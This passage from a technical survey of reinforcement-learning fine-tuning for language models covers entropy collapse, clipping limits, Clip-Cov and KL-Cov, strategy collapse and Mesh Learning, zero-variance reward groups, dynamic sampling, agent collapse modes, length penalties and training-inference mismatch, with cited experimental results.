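With the usual upper clipping limit of 1.2, a token in a good answer stops gaining once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.9 can never reach this limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08. The limit therefore restricts only tokens that start below 0.83, and mostly rare ones. *DAPO* raised the limit to 1.28, a change known as "clip-higher", so that rare tokens in good answers could gain more in each round.

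Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the lower limit has the opposite effect. When it stops a rare token in a bad answer from losing more probability, it preserves an alternative and so raises entropy. To separate this from learning, they analysed random rewards, which carry no information about the answers. The pushes up and down then cancel on average, and only the effect of clipping remains:

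$$\Delta H\ \propto\ p\,(S_{\rm low}-H)-q\,(S_{\rm high}-H)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of picking a token that has fallen past the lower limit, and $q$ the chance of picking one that has risen past the upper limit. $S_{\rm low}$ and $S_{\rm high}$ are the averages of $-\log\pi$ over those tokens, and $H$ is the average over all tokens. If the clipped tokens are rarer than average, both brackets are positive. Clipping at the lower limit then raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit lowers it, even though the rewards are noise.

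This result depends on how pretrained language models distribute probability, and it might not hold for other distributions. A few tokens usually hold most of the probability, so the tokens that change by a large proportion are mostly rare. The proof also covers only simplified updates, but Park and colleagues found that entropy moved in the same directions when they trained models on mathematics with real rewards.

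Jin and colleagues' experiments agree. They changed the limits for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ranked the runs by how much entropy they kept:

| Distance of the limits from 1 | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.2 below, 0.28 above | Rose |
| No clipping | Fell, but less than in the runs below |
| 0.12 below, 0.2 above | Fell less than with the default |
| 0.2 below, 0.2 above (default) | Fell |
| 0.28 below, 0.2 above | Fell most |

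The run without clipping kept more entropy than the default run, so the default clipping limits lowered entropy on balance. More updates per batch strengthened the limits' effect, whether they raised or lowered entropy. Going from one update to four also raised training reward, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one point, and pass@64, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, fell.

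### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues looked for the tokens that lower entropy the most. They scored each token by multiplying how far its log-probability was above the batch average by how far its advantage was. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the mean score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. A very small number of tokens caused much of the fall in entropy.

The paper tested two ways of restraining these tokens. Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, about two per 10,000 in the batch, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a penalty for moving their probabilities away from those of the policy that sampled them. The penalty applied to the top 0.2% of tokens in the 7B model and the top 0.02% in the 32B model.

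The researchers compared both methods with ordinary GRPO and clip-higher on mathematics, with 256 prompts per round, eight answers per prompt and eight updates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, mean of seven tests | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 | 32B, mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.2 | 39.1 | 21.8 | 84.2 | 45.2 |
| Clip-higher | 18.1 | 39.8 | 35.6 | 77.2 | 46.5 |
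| Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 87.0 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 22.6 | 41.1 | 36.8 | 84.6 | 51.6 |

The means are plain averages of the seven published scores. Cui and colleagues report slightly different averages, which put KL-Cov first for the 7B model as well. The gain over GRPO was about 2 points for the small model and 5 to 6 for the large one. Clip-higher helped early on, but its runs gradually became unstable and their accuracy declined.

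### Entropy bonuses and sampling temperature

The classic way to preserve entropy is to add it to the objective, multiplied by a fixed coefficient. When Cui and colleagues tried this, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had very little effect, and 0.01 raised entropy so much that the policy's choices became close to random. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty towards a reference model also kept entropy steady, but accuracy got worse.

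Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus whose coefficient changed during training. The coefficient increased while entropy was below the target and decreased while entropy was above it, and the bonus applied only below the target. A fixed coefficient can't adjust when the pressure on entropy changes. Their success is with one 7B model on mathematics, but it shows that bonuses can work.

Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, which makes the policy choose unlikely tokens more often. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that raising the temperature of a collapsing policy adds a component to the update that increases entropy, but this component can be too small to stop entropy from falling. *Scaling Up RL* used a temperature of 1.2 in NVIDIA's long ProRL run and found that a high temperature only delayed the collapse, so it also raised the upper clipping limit to 1.4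 and kept a small KL penalty.

### A search agent whose entropy collapsed and then exploded

Verma describes five versions of one agent, a Qwen3-4B model trained with LoRA to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The answers in each group grew more similar, and learning stalled.

The second version had a large entropy bonus, and entropy exploded until the model wrote incoherent text. The third version's smaller bonus also failed, though the book's summaries disagree about how. According to one, entropy exploded more slowly, and according to another, the pressure towards collapse returned. Clip-higher, in the fourth version, only delayed the collapse. The fifth version combined Clip-Cov with an upper limit of 1.28, and its entropy fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750.

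Verma credits Clip-Cov, but the fifth version also used a new reward that counted good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. These are also single runs, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

The accuracy figures were also unreliable. At step 750, the fifth version scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test set. Two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. It remained the best of the five versions, but by an uncertain margin. The series is better evidence about entropy than about accuracy. It shows that a fixed bonus can make entropy explode quickly instead of collapsing slowly.

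### Low entropy does not always mean failure

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods and found that entropy did not predict which would do best. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA for one pass through 8,000 problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using one random seed. The table shows some of the 7B results in percent.

| Method | MATH500, one answer | MATH500, pass@64 | Solution methods retained |
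|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

GTPO, a GRPO variant designed to control gradients and entropy, drove entropy close to zero early in training. It still solved 71.0% of the problems with one answer each, almost as many as GRPO, while KL-Cov solved fewer. But KL-Cov had the best average over five mathematics tests among the 7B models, and Clip-Cov had the best among the 3B models. Some of those tests are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

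Low entropy did have a drawback. GTPO had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes, and the 7B model's score fell from 94.8% before training to 89.6%. GTPO also preserved the smallest share of the model's original ways of solving problems, as estimated by grouping correct solutions by method. A developer who needs one good answer might not notice this loss, but it matters more in a longer run, because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the policy still samples.

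Average entropy can also fall harmlessly because the model gets more answers right. In all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones. This was also true when comparing answers to the same questions, although for two models the difference could have been chance. If wrong answers have an entropy of 0.6 and right ones 0.3, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers average entropy from 0.51 to 0.36, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied.

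A method designed to protect entropy can also fail. At step 3,600, the 7B Clip-Cov run scored 60.8% on MATH500. Four hundred steps later its score was 0.2%, and it stayed low for the rest of the run. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600.) The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues suspect that once nearly every answer was wrong, the rewards gave the model almost nothing to learn from.

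These steps were very small. One pass through 8,000 problems took more than 4,000 steps, so each step covered on average fewer than two problems, or fewer than 16 rollouts. By step 3,600 the model had produced fewer than 58,000 rollouts, a number that *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reached in about 56 steps.

Jin and colleagues found another problem with low entropy. After GRPO training, their model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. Its confidence therefore became a worse guide to whether it was right. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up entropy collapse, worsened this effect, and a positive bonus reduced it.

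### Strategy collapse

Entropy reflects differences in wording as well as in method. A model that knows only one method can have fairly high entropy if it phrases that method in many ways, while a model that knows several can have lower entropy if it writes each one predictably. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that late collapses happen because the model loses methods. They call this strategy collapse, in which distinct ways of solving a problem become harder and harder for the model to reach, even when a prompt asks for them.

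One definition of a strategy groups answers by how they respond to training. The dot product of two answers' log-probability gradients, taken with respect to the model's weights, shows whether reinforcing one answer makes the other more or less likely. Answers belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and respond almost identically to updates from the other answers. On MATH-500 problems, the resulting groups matched recognisable solution methods, as judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

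The theory has two parts. The first theorem states that, as long as accuracy has not collapsed, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO will very probably move nearly all the probability for a problem onto one strategy. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy:

$$|\mathcal{S}|\ \ge\ c\,m\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of test problems, $P$ is the accuracy, $m$ is the number of strategies per problem at the start, and $c$ is a constant. $\gamma$ is the chance that a strategy for one problem gives the correct answer to another. Huang and colleagues argue that accuracy collapses once training reduces the number of strategies below this minimum.

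The minimum looks too low to support that argument. With 30 problems, 43% accuracy, four equally likely strategies per problem at the start, and $\gamma=0$, the constant in the proof gives a minimum of about six strategies for the whole test. A model with only one strategy left per problem would still have thirty. The theorems may describe a real pressure toward collapse, but they don't show that collapse must follow, so the case depends on the experiments.

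#### The Mirrored Entanglement Index

Tracking strategies directly would be too expensive during training, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI):

$$\mathrm{MEI}=\frac{\lVert v_1+\dots+v_G\rVert^2}{\lVert v_1\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert v_G\rVert^2}$$

Each $v_i$ is the gradient of one answer's log-probability with respect to the logits, and $G$ is the number of answers per prompt, which was 16 in the study. The index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and rises to $G$ if they are identical.

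The researchers set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level in two Qwen models before reinforcement learning. If all 16 gradients have the same length, the index reaches this threshold when their average cosine similarity is only 0.0009.

In the GRPO run that Huang and colleagues present, the index passed the threshold early in training and surged much later, and accuracy then collapsed. Passing the threshold gave plenty of warning but did not show when the collapse would come. It may also be harmless on some tasks. Their theory doesn't predict a collapse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, because each question has only four possible answers and a strategy for one can easily produce the right letter for another.

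#### Why a fixed penalty may not be enough

GRPO, DAPO and GSPO all eventually collapsed on AIME 2026 problems, as did GRPO with either the usual KL penalty or a penalty based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. A third theorem shows that a penalty can fail if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty's strength. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty then still puts nearly all its probability on that strategy.

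Suppose two strategies start equally likely and earn average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty gives the better strategy 73% of the probability when the KL coefficient is 0.1, and 99.995% when it is 0.01. A strong enough penalty would keep both strategies, but it would also slow useful learning.

#### Mesh Learning

In Mesh Learning, Huang and colleagues' remedy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short hints for each problem before training, each naming a different method without giving any calculations or the answer. During training, the policy writes a separate group of answers for each hint. After training, it receives no hints and has to propose a method itself.

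The second part is a penalty for uneven progress. For each method, the software calculates how much more probable the correct answers have become since the start of training. A softmax turns the four gains into shares, and the penalty pushes every share towards 25%. If one method has gained 2 units of log-probability and the others none, its share is 71% and theirs are about 10% each, so the penalty holds back the leading method and helps the other three. It doesn't oppose gains common to all four.

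The table compares Mesh Learning with the best of the five ordinary recipes on each test. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four attempts per problem.

| Model | Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Best ordinary recipe | 10.0 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mesh Learning | 13.3 | 16.7 | 73.4 | 36.7 |
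| Qwen3-4B | Best ordinary recipe | 43.3 | 43.3 | 84.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

Mesh Learning also beat GRPO and DAPO on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, by 3.3 to 11.5 points on the same four tests. On LiveCodeBench, it beat DAPO by about 4 points with both Qwen3-4B and the Phi model. The largest gain in the table, 13.4 points on AIME 2026, is only about four of the 30 problems.

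The results with many attempts are more direct evidence that the method preserves variety. With 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved at least once was higher than with the ordinary recipes, by 32.6 percentage points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025.

The hints come from a much stronger model, which could by itself explain the improvement. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the same hints to the ordinary recipes without the balancing penalty, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or got worse. GRPO on Qwen3-4B, for example, remained at 43.3% on AIME 2026. The number of hints mattered somewhat. With three per problem instead of four, Mesh Learning scored 52.5% on AIME 2026 and 44.6% on GPQA, the latter below ordinary GSPO's 45.8%.

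## When every sampled answer scores the same

A zero-variance group, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, gives GRPO no reward signal. Such groups are common early in training on hard tasks, when most answers are wrong, and late in a successful run, when most are right.

### How much signal remains

Suppose each answer to a prompt is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and earns 1 if correct and 0 if not. A group of $g$ answers has no signal with probability

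$$P(\text{no signal})=p^g+(1-p)^g$$

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, also derive the expected variance of the rewards within a group:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

If a share $\bar r$ of the answers in a group is correct, the variance is $\bar r-\bar r^2$. The expected value of $\bar r$ is $p$, and the expected value of $\bar r^2$ is $p^2+p(1-p)/g$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula.

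| Success rate | Expected variance, 8 answers | No signal, 8 answers | No signal, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85% | 72% |
| 0.50 | 0.219 | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 0.140 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 92% | 85% |

At a success rate of 0.95, a batch of 512 prompts with eight answers each has only about 172 groups whose answers differ in score. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so each of these groups still provides a full-strength signal, but the update is noisier because it averages over fewer of them.

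Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes uniform scores more common at the same average success rate. For example, a policy that always solves half its problems and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 0.5 but gets no learning signal, because all its sampled answers to any one problem score the same.

Even in short runs, a large share of groups can give no training signal. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that only about 34% of groups had mixed rewards over the first 200 steps of training a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. In most of the other groups, all eight answers were wrong. Two larger models had mixed rewards in 44% to 49% of groups, and more of their remaining groups were all correct. In the tool-calling runs of *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), only around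 20% of prompts gave any signal.

The share of problems whose sampled answers are all correct tends to grow as training continues, as it did throughout *DAPO*'s training of Qwen2.5-32B. But *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that the share of discarded problems, those whose answers all score the same, levels off below 100% because the model keeps getting both right and wrong answers on some problems.

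### How a KL penalty can take over

A zero-variance group still changes the weights if the objective includes a KL penalty, which applies to every token whatever the rewards. The penalty has no gradient at the start of a run, when the policy and the reference model are identical, but its gradient grows as they move apart. Late in a run, the KL gradient is therefore likely to be large while fewer groups contribute to the reward gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser, also divides updates by the recent size of the gradient, so even a small KL gradient can move the weights noticeably once the reward gradient has shrunk.

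In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance after sorting prompts into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the KL term dominated the updates when a model trained only on 190 problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

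This pull may be harmless when every answer is right, because drifting back toward the reference model should eventually produce some wrong answers and restore the signal. When every answer is wrong, there may be nothing to oppose the drift. *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a chapter in a Manning textbook, warns from its own illustrative runs that the KL term can contribute to collapse when rewards vanish.

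### Dynamic sampling and its costs

*DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. Adding it to *DAPO*'s other changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change.

The amount of sampling needed rises steeply as the policy improves. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.95, the software would need to sample about three groups of eight answers for each group it kept. At 0.99, it would need about 13. The extra sampling also distorts comparisons between runs, because papers usually count only the updates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that one reported step can involve, for example, five rounds of sampling.

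*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not add much time, because the slowest answers determine the waiting time in many systems, and reports that its run reached the same accuracy sooner with it. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which presents a model that rates image quality, found the overhead too high. Dynamic sampling removed the 15.75% of groups without signal and slightly improved the ratings, but it needed 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time. Replacing 15.75% of groups should require only about 1.2 times as many rollouts, so the software probably also resampled inefficiently.

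Filtering doesn't always improve accuracy either. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) found that plain GRPO beat the filtered version on a 1.5B model, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that filtering raised the training objective but did not improve accuracy. Training settings may explain some of the disagreement between studies. According to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), which prompt-selection method looks best can depend on the learning rate or on the balance between the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt.

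*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. Plain GRPO has much the same bias, because the groups that dynamic sampling discards have no reward signal anyway. Dynamic sampling fills the batch but doesn't help with problems that the policy almost never solves.

Some alternatives avoid part of this waste. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's difficulty and skips unpromising ones before sampling any answers. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) returns discarded questions to the pool. By the end of its runs, three quarters of the useful groups came from questions that had previously given no signal, split about equally between those that had been too hard and those that had been too easy. Permanently removing such questions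 would be a mistake in a long training run.

### Starting checkpoints with low entropy

The problem can begin before reinforcement learning starts. In work presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to imitate solutions to 5,000 programming problems. They saved five checkpoints, after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, and then trained each for 400 steps with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt, no KL penalty and three random seeds.

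Before reinforcement learning, more imitation training raised accuracy from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. The checkpoint that started out most accurate then did worst during reinforcement learning. Its pass@10 (success within ten attempts) peaked at 48.1%, compared with 80.6% for the checkpoint with the least imitation training.

In one seed, the worst checkpoint's pass@10 fell from 52.7% at step 50 to 17.6% at step 200, and its accuracy with one attempt fell from 8.5% to 2.0%. Aphale and Liu explain this as a self-reinforcing cycle:

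1. Imitation training leaves the model with low entropy.
2. Its rollouts become nearly identical, and accuracy falls.
3. Most groups then receive identical rewards. At 2.0% accuracy, the formula gives 85%.
4. The gradient almost vanishes, so the policy can't move back toward correct answers.
5. Leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each update, erode the policy further.

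With eight answers per group, more than half the groups have no signal once the success rate falls below 8.3%. Doubling the group size to 16 lowers this threshold only to 4.2%.

The cycle is a good explanation of why a failing policy gets stuck, but not of why accuracy fell in the first place. According to the formula, only 19% of groups would have no signal at the starting accuracy of 18.7%. The policy also partly recovered, reaching a pass@10 of 33.1% by step 400, so the cycle was possible to escape.

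The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. In a fuller evaluation after training, with 128 samples per problem, the checkpoint with the least imitation training scored 59.7% and the one with the most scored 55.3%, a far smaller gap than between their peaks. All five checkpoints scored lower on this evaluation than they had before reinforcement learning. Checkpoints of a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started at 35% to 41% accuracy and did not collapse. This fits the threshold, but the two models also differ in other ways.

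Two attempted remedies failed. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the worst checkpoint's peak from 52.7% to 46.1%. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on every token, raised accuracy before reinforcement learning to 60.0%, but pass@10 then peaked at 21.4%. A model's pass@10 can't be lower than its single-attempt accuracy on the same test, so either the model lost most of its ability before the first check at step 50 or the two tests were not comparable.

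Aphale and Liu recommend starting from a different checkpoint. The one with 1.9 passes of imitation training finished at 64.3% on the fuller evaluation, nine points above the one with 5.8 passes. They did not test entropy controls such as Clip-Cov.

### The Echo Trap in agents

Multi-turn agents can lose their reward variance in a similar way. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple games for 100 to 200 steps, with eight prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Early rollouts reasoned in varied ways, but later ones repeated the same phrases. The paper calls this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a few reasoning patterns that happened to earn reward, until the policy hardly tries anything else.

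They describe a typical pattern of collapsing reward variance, falling entropy and spiking gradients. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, the standard deviation of rewards dropped sharply at step 40 under PPO. Average reward collapsed around step 90, when the gradient norm also spiked. Other runs followed the pattern less closely. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the variance and the average reward fell together near step 10, and in some GRPO runs entropy rose rapidly instead of falling.

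The remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the prompts whose rewards vary most, removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the most varied 75% of rollouts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% avoided it for the rest of the run. Filtering helped GRPO only modestly.

*RAGEN-2* tested a similar filter in runs of up to 400 steps, mostly with Qwen2.5-3B. With GRPO, the filter raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%. Because the filter doesn't replace the prompts it drops, it shortened each step by 26% to 41% in a test on Sokoban. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made FrozenLake's outcomes mostly random, since rewards then vary through luck as well as skill.

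Wang and colleagues also found a form of collapse that entropy doesn't reveal, which they call template collapse. The agent's reasoning still varies in wording but hardly depends on the input. They attribute this to the imbalance between reward and regularisation gradients described above.

### Control tokens that leak into text

Tool-using agents mark the start of a tool call and the end of a turn with control tokens. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 300 tasks and found that these tokens became too probable. At first, the tokens appeared in the middle of ordinary text. Later, most outputs were little more than one token opening a tool call and another ending the turn. Average success on BFCL-V3, a test of tool use over several turns, fell from 3.5% to zero for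 this model and from 12.5% to 1.5% for Qwen3-1.7B.

A loss of reward variance did not trigger this problem, but the two can make each other worse. Once every rollout is malformed, they all fail, and GRPO has no successful example to reinforce.

The models kept some of their ability to use tools. On ACEBench, a different test with its own format for tool calls, the collapsed Qwen2.5 model scored 24.8%, close to the original model's 26.0%. When Hao and colleagues gave the same model unfamiliar tasks in the format it had trained on, it scored zero, down from 31.6% before training.

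Their remedy alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions to tasks that the policy failed. This raised success on BFCL-V3 to 20.0% for the Qwen2.5 model and 23.3% for the Qwen3 model. Adding written reflections on the policy's mistakes raised the Qwen2.5 result further, to 25.8%, but lowered the Qwen3 result to 19.5%. Supervised training alone reached 16.8% for Qwen2.5 and 20.0% for Qwen3, so it accounts for much of the gain. Doing all the supervised training first was less reliable, because the Qwen3 model still collapsed to zero afterwards.

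The remedy also made the Qwen2.5 model depend more on the training format. On ACEBench's own format, it scored 8.8% without the reflections and 12.0% with them, both less than half the original model's score.

### Training samples that share long prefixes

The Qwen team met a related collapse while training *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a pair of models that simulate environments for other agents. Each model predicts what a terminal or website would return, given the session's history and the agent's next action. A session with 20 turns can supply 20 training samples, but the sample for the last turn contains all 19 earlier turns.

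Reinforcement learning collapsed quickly when the team used many turns from each session, and taking only one turn per session solved the problem. The team relates the collapse to the Echo Trap, which is plausible because near-duplicate samples could repeatedly push the policy in the same direction. But taking one turn per session also makes each batch more varied, so the fix doesn't confirm that explanation.

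### Length penalties

Rewarding something else as well, such as brevity, can restore a signal to zero-variance groups, but it can be dangerous. In the 1,200-step experiments with Qwen3-1.7B described earlier, Lee and colleagues gave correct answers a bonus for being short and tried three weights for a length penalty on wrong answers. Each group had 16 answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. Before training, accuracy was 88.8% and answers averaged 5,553 tokens.

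| Penalty weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first seed) | 88.6% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second seed) | 87.8% | 67.8% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% | 82.8% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Training collapsed at all three penalty weights, and in one of two seeds when only correct answers were rewarded for brevity. Five runs are too few to establish how much the penalty raises the risk. The study's wider comparison is stronger evidence, since all eight methods with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others.

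GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which helps explain why a tiny length penalty matters. Suppose two answers are both wrong, one with 4,000 tokens and the other with 4,100, and the penalty is 0.01 times the length divided by the 8,192-token limit. Their rewards are −0.0049 and −0.0050, but their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one were right and the other wrong. A weight of 0.10 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the weight.

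The danger is that advantages stay large however trivial the differences in length become. Lee and colleagues go further and say that advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more alike, but an advantage in a group of 16 can't exceed about 3.9.

The paper's explanation depends on longer wrong answers losing more reward, but the printed formula for these three runs deducts the most from the shortest ones. Either the formula has a sign error or the explanation doesn't apply to these runs.

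The same amplification can affect correct answers. As accuracy rises, more groups are entirely correct, and with a brevity bonus, the rewards within those groups differ only by answer length. This would explain why removing the penalty on wrong answers is not enough.

ACOER, the researchers' remedy, rewards brevity only in correct answers, judging it against the recent average length of correct answers. It raises the bonus's weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% at a time when accuracy drops by two points or more. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with an average of 2,134 tokens, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Training with the fixed bonus also avoided collapse in one of two seeds, so more runs are needed to tell how much safer ACOER is.

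## When sampling and training software disagree

Most reinforcement-learning systems hold two copies of the policy. One generates rollouts in a program built for fast text generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, and the other computes gradients in a training program, such as FSDP or Megatron. Although the system copies the new weights across after every step, the two programs still give slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. This training-inference mismatch starts small, but in some runs it grows over hundreds of steps and the reward collapses.

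### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice, rounding to BF16 each time, both additions round back down to 1. If it adds the two small numbers together first, the total is 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078.

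Sampling and training programs use different kernels (low-level GPU routines), which add numbers in different orders. The sampling program also writes one token at a time, while the training program processes a whole answer at once. Even the same program can give different results for the same input, because the number of requests it handles together can change how the GPU splits up a sum. Some developers also sample in FP8, an 8-bit number format, to save time.

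Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a rounding error can change which experts the model picks. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs' logits. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the logits differed by about the size of a rounding error. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were just as small, but a few were far larger, especially when the programs had picked different experts at many layers.

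### How small errors add up over a long answer

Let $\mu_{\rm old}$ be the policy as the sampling program computes it, and $\pi_{\rm old}$ the same weights in the training program. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split a token's full probability ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\mu_{\rm old}(o_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\rm old}(o_t)}{\mu_{\rm old}(o_t)}}_{k_t}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\rm old}(o_t)}}_{\rho_t}$$

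The factor $k_t$ measures the mismatch between the sampling and training programs, and $\rho_t$ measures how far the weights have moved since sampling. Making only one update per batch keeps $\rho_t$ at 1 but does not correct $k_t$, so training that looks on-policy is slightly off-policy.

Suppose the log-probabilities from the training and sampling programs differ at each token by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 10,000 tokens, the log-ratio for the whole answer has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A log-ratio of 1 means that the answer is 2.7 times as probable under the training program as under the sampling program. Errors that are always in the same direction add up much faster, so a constant difference of only 0.0001 per token would also shift the total by 1.

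An error of 0.01 is realistic. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the standard deviation of $k_t$ during training. It barely changed in a dense 7B model, from 0.0106 to 0.0108, but rose from 0.014 to 0.027 in a 30B mixture-of-experts model. At 0.027, one standard deviation over a 10,000-token answer is a factor of about 15.

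### ByteDance's four failed runs

Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance (September 2025) described four failed GRPO runs in *When Speed Kills Stability*. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems by calling tools over several turns, with 64 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The on-policy runs made one update per step on all 1,024 rollouts, and the off-policy runs made four updates on 256 rollouts each. All four runs trained well for a while before the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed.

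The usual fixes did not help. Stale rollouts could not explain the on-policy failures, so the researchers suspected the sampling software. This inference was sensible but not proof, because a failing model might also cause a large mismatch between sampling and training. The researchers have since narrowed some of the post's claims and corrected several of its derivations and interpretations of figures.

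### VeXact, a test without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the suspicion directly. The researchers built VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the training program's probabilities bit for bit. Both programs use the same model code and kernels and compute every sum in a fixed order regardless of batch size, which reduces speed somewhat.

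The first experiments used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping to mask the effect of the mismatch. Two runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with a batch size of 512. The run that sampled with vLLM improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. The run that used VeXact kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A dense 1.7B model was also much more stable with VeXact.

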